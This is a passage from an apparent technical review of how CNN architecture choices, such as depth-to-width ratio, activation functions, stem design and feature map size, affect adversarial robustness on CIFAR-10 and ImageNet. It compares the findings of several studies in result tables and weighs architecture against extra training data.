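Robust accuracy rose as the networks became deeper and narrower, peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the widening factors was 7 to 3, and then fell quickly. A standard WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30. For the same amount of computation, a 7 to 3 ratio gives 35 blocks and factors that add up to 15. This network was more robust than a WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters.

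Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, found a similar rule on ImageNet. They measured the shape of a network with n stages by dividing the number of filters W by the number of blocks D in each stage, and averaging over every stage except the last:

$$\text{width-to-depth ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

ResNet-50 has a width-to-depth ratio of 32, the average of 64/3, 128/4 and 256/6. In a random sample of networks, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

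The two rules use different units, but one can convert the 7-to-3 design into the other rule's units because Wide ResNets have 16, 32 and 64 filters in their three stages before widening.

| Network | Blocks in each stage | Filters in each stage | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 60 |
| Redesign by Huang, Lu and colleagues | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224, 192 | 10.9 |
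| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 32 |
| Redesign by Peng and colleagues | 5, 8, 13, 1 | 36, 72, 140, 270 | 9.0 |

Both redesigns fall within the range that Peng and colleagues recommend, although the two groups used different datasets and training methods. This agreement makes the preference for deep, narrow networks one of the better supported findings in this area. The finding does not fit the Lipschitz bound well, because if weights shrink with width in the usual way, the bound depends only on depth, and shallow networks should be more robust.

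Making a network deeper and narrower improves robustness only up to a point. In *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper by Peng and colleagues, making networks of a fixed size ever deeper eventually caused catastrophic overfitting, in which the training loss suddenly drops and robustness collapses. This is a known risk of training on fast one-step attacks, which Peng and colleagues used to choose their design. But Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with 10-step PGD and also saw robustness fall beyond their best ratio, so one-step training is probably not the only reason for the limit.

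None of these studies measured which features the deeper networks learned. Depth could make robust features easier to represent, or it could just make adversarial training work better.

### Blocks and activation functions

Peng and colleagues also changed components of ResNet-50 while keeping it at about 26 million parameters. The table shows ImageNet accuracy as they added each change to the previous ones.

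| Change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Deeper, narrower stages | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| Different stem | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 62.0% | 39.7% |

With a form of adversarial training that takes more compute, the redesign raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 35.0% to 44.1%. An ordinary WRN-101-2, which has 127 million parameters, reached 42.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same principles typically added one to three points.

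Huang, Lu and colleagues disagreed with Peng and colleagues about two of these parts. One is the squeeze-and-excitation block, which computes the mean of each channel, passes these means through two small layers and uses the result to strengthen or weaken whole channels. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 unless they added a skip connection around it, while Peng and colleagues found that it increased robustness on ImageNet without one.

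Peng and colleagues attribute the conflict to the reduction ratio, which determines how narrow the small layers are. They used a ratio of 4 and say the earlier study tested only 16. In their tests on a Wide ResNet, higher ratios gave lower robustness. But the block made the network worse than the baseline only at ratios above 32, so a ratio of 16 should not have done harm. Some other difference between the studies, such as the training method, must also matter.

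Which activation function works best depends on the training settings. SiLU resembles ReLU but has a smooth curve in place of the sharp corner at zero. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, with no other change, raised the PGD accuracy of Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 3.5 points. In the CIFAR experiments of Huang, Lu and colleagues, ReLU usually did better under their basic training method, while SiLU did better when they trained for 400 epochs and averaged the weights. Smooth functions were also sensitive to weight decay, particularly when it was applied to the learned parameters of the batch normalization layers.

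The final design by Huang, Lu and colleagues keeps ReLU and combines the 7-to-3 rule with a different residual block. Of the changes to the block, splitting its channels into groups and feeding each group's output into the next helped most, raising PGD accuracy by two points in a large network. Across four network sizes on CIFAR-10, the full design was 2.8 to 3.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack than Wide ResNets that use about the same amount of computation, and it had roughly half as many parameters.

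### The first layers

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a transformer-like design, is more robust than ResNet-50 after adversarial training. To find out why, Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt. They trained the networks on ImageNet against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and tested them on 1,000 images with AutoAttack's two PGD variants.

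| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% |

The modified ResNet-50 also uses GELU, another smooth activation function, but adds depthwise convolutions and a patch stem, a first layer that cuts the image into separate 4×4 squares. These two additions closed most of the gap to ConvNeXt, leaving 2.2 points, or only 22 images.

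The comparison with XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutions, is less reliable because other researchers trained that network with a different recipe. XCiT was also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, which none of the four networks was trained against, so even a fair ℓ∞ ranking would not show which design is best.

In a shorter experiment, Croce and Hein tested the changes separately. A plain ResNet-50 with ReLU had an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 28.1%. The patch stem alone lowered this to 27.4%, and GELU alone raised it to 29.6%. Together, they raised it to 33.4%, a far larger gain than the sum of their separate effects. Studies that change one part at a time can miss such combinations, which may be one reason their recommendations conflict.

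The patch stem had a much larger effect on ℓ2 attacks, alone raising robust accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%. Croce and Hein suggest that this is because the stem handles each patch separately, which reduces the number of dimensions. For a perturbation of d values, the ℓ2 length is at most √d times the largest single change (the ℓ∞ length). This factor is 388 for a whole 224×224 colour image but only 6.9 for a 4×4 patch. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are therefore more alike within a patch, so training against one may help more against the other.

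Peng and colleagues prefer a different stem. Their baseline ResNet-50 shrinks its input with a stride-2 convolution and then immediately with max pooling. Postponing the second reduction until the first residual block raised PGD accuracy by 2.5 points, while a patch stem raised it by 1.1. The patch stem did about as well when its patches overlapped more, gaining 2.6 points when neighbouring patches were only one pixel apart. Overlap and gentler shrinking both seem to help. However, Peng and colleagues compared these stems with ReLU, whereas the patch stem worked best for Croce and Hein with GELU.

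### Larger feature maps before pooling

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, studied the average pooling at the end of the network, which reduces each feature map to a single number. If a perturbation changes each position of the map at random, some changes are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel in the average. A larger map has more positions, so its average should change less.

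They make this precise for a map of height H and width W. Suppose the disturbances are independent, average zero and lie between a and b. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the pooled value moves by γ or more:

$$P\left(|\text{change}| \ge \gamma\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

If b − a is 1 and γ is 0.25, the bound is 27% for a 4×4 map and 0.07% for an 8×8 map. With max pooling, a larger map is more likely to contain a large disturbance, so the corresponding bound gets worse as the map grows.

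An attacker has no reason to produce independent disturbances. If the attack raises every position by 0.25, the average rises by 0.25 however large the map is. The proof therefore covers random noise rather than adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks rarely meet the independence condition and rely on experiments to show that the idea still works.

One study enlarged the final feature maps of a ResNet-18 from 4×4 to 8×8 by changing one stride from 2 to 1, and trained the network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Changing a second stride enlarged the maps to 16×16.

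| Final feature map | Average pooling, clean / PGD | Max pooling, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 82.6% / 53.5% | 81.5% / 53.3% |
| 8×8 | 84.1% / 55.4% | 81.1% / 52.9% |
| 16×16 | 82.7% / 55.0% | 78.6% / 50.2% |

Changing a stride adds no parameters, but it makes the network do more computation on finer maps, which could improve robustness even without averaging. The max pooling results count against this, because those networks did the same extra computation and became less robust. The 16×16 network with average pooling had almost the same clean accuracy as the original, but its robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher, so the gain came from more stable predictions.

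Under AutoAttack, the 8×8 version gained 0.7 to 1.7 points with most of the training methods that Xu and colleagues tried. It lost 0.6 points with one method that tends to overfit, but it gained when they stopped that training early.

AlexNet and VGG-16 each gained more than five points under PGD from similar changes, although both use max pooling by default. Xu and colleagues attribute these larger gains to how the original designs shrink their feature maps, which leaves more room for improvement. Keeping fine detail through more of the network may therefore matter as much as the averaging at the end.

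### Rankings before and after adversarial training

After standard training on CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found VGG-16 more robust than ResNet-50. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, VGG-16 had 43.3% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-18 had 53.5%. The stride changes raised these figures to 48.6% and 55.4%, so aggressive downsampling could account for about a third of the gap between the two networks.

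The two experiments used different ResNets and budgets, but they suggest that VGG's advantage after standard training does not come from an unusual ability to learn robust features. VGG could still rely less on non-robust features when both kinds are available. Adversarial training does not test this, because it only shows how well a network can classify using robust features alone.

Valentim and colleagues used evolutionary search to find a network that resisted a one-step attack after standard training. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, however, only 0.1% of its correct answers remained correct. Its apparent robustness to ℓ∞ attacks was therefore specific to the weak one-step attack used to guide the search.

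Even with adversarial training, the evolved network had no advantage against ℓ∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classified 34% of all test images, or about 40% of those it had classified correctly before the attack. The network from which the search had started correctly classified 40% of all test images with an eighth of the parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the shared training recipe suited the smaller network better. The evolved network did better against ℓ2 attacks, keeping 71% of its correct answers compared with 61% for the starting network.

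### Architecture compared with data and training

Extra training data has a much larger effect on robust accuracy than any of these redesigns. Peng and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 and their redesigned version of it with and without additional images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training images | WRN-70-16 | Redesigned version | Gain from redesign |
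|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.2% | 52.1% | 1.9 points |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.0% | 66.3% | 1.3 points |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.4 points |

The 71.1% was the best result on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, when Peng and colleagues published it in 2023. Generated images raised the standard network's accuracy by up to 20.5 points, while the redesign added at most 1.9. But this comparison overstates the effect of the data alone, because training with generated images also used much more computation.

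Training on extra real images also improves robustness. In experiments by Huang, Wang and colleagues, a WRN-34-12 trained with a method that used 500,000 extra images reached 61.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about nine points more than with the best method that didn't use them. Changing the training loss made less difference. With three different losses, the same network scored between 49.2% and 51.8%, a range of 2.6 points, which is similar to the gain from a good redesign of the network.

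Researchers would have to vary data, computation and network size each over a wide range to separate their effects. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) addresses this problem using scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with such quantities, and includes an evaluation with human participants.

Although the gains in the table shrink with more data, architecture continues to matter for smaller networks. The redesign by Peng and colleagues improved a WRN-28-10 by 3.5 points with CIFAR-10 alone and by 3.4 points with a million generated images. With those images, the redesigned network had roughly a seventh of the parameters of a standard WRN-70-16 and reached 65.1%, about the same as the larger network trained on the same images.
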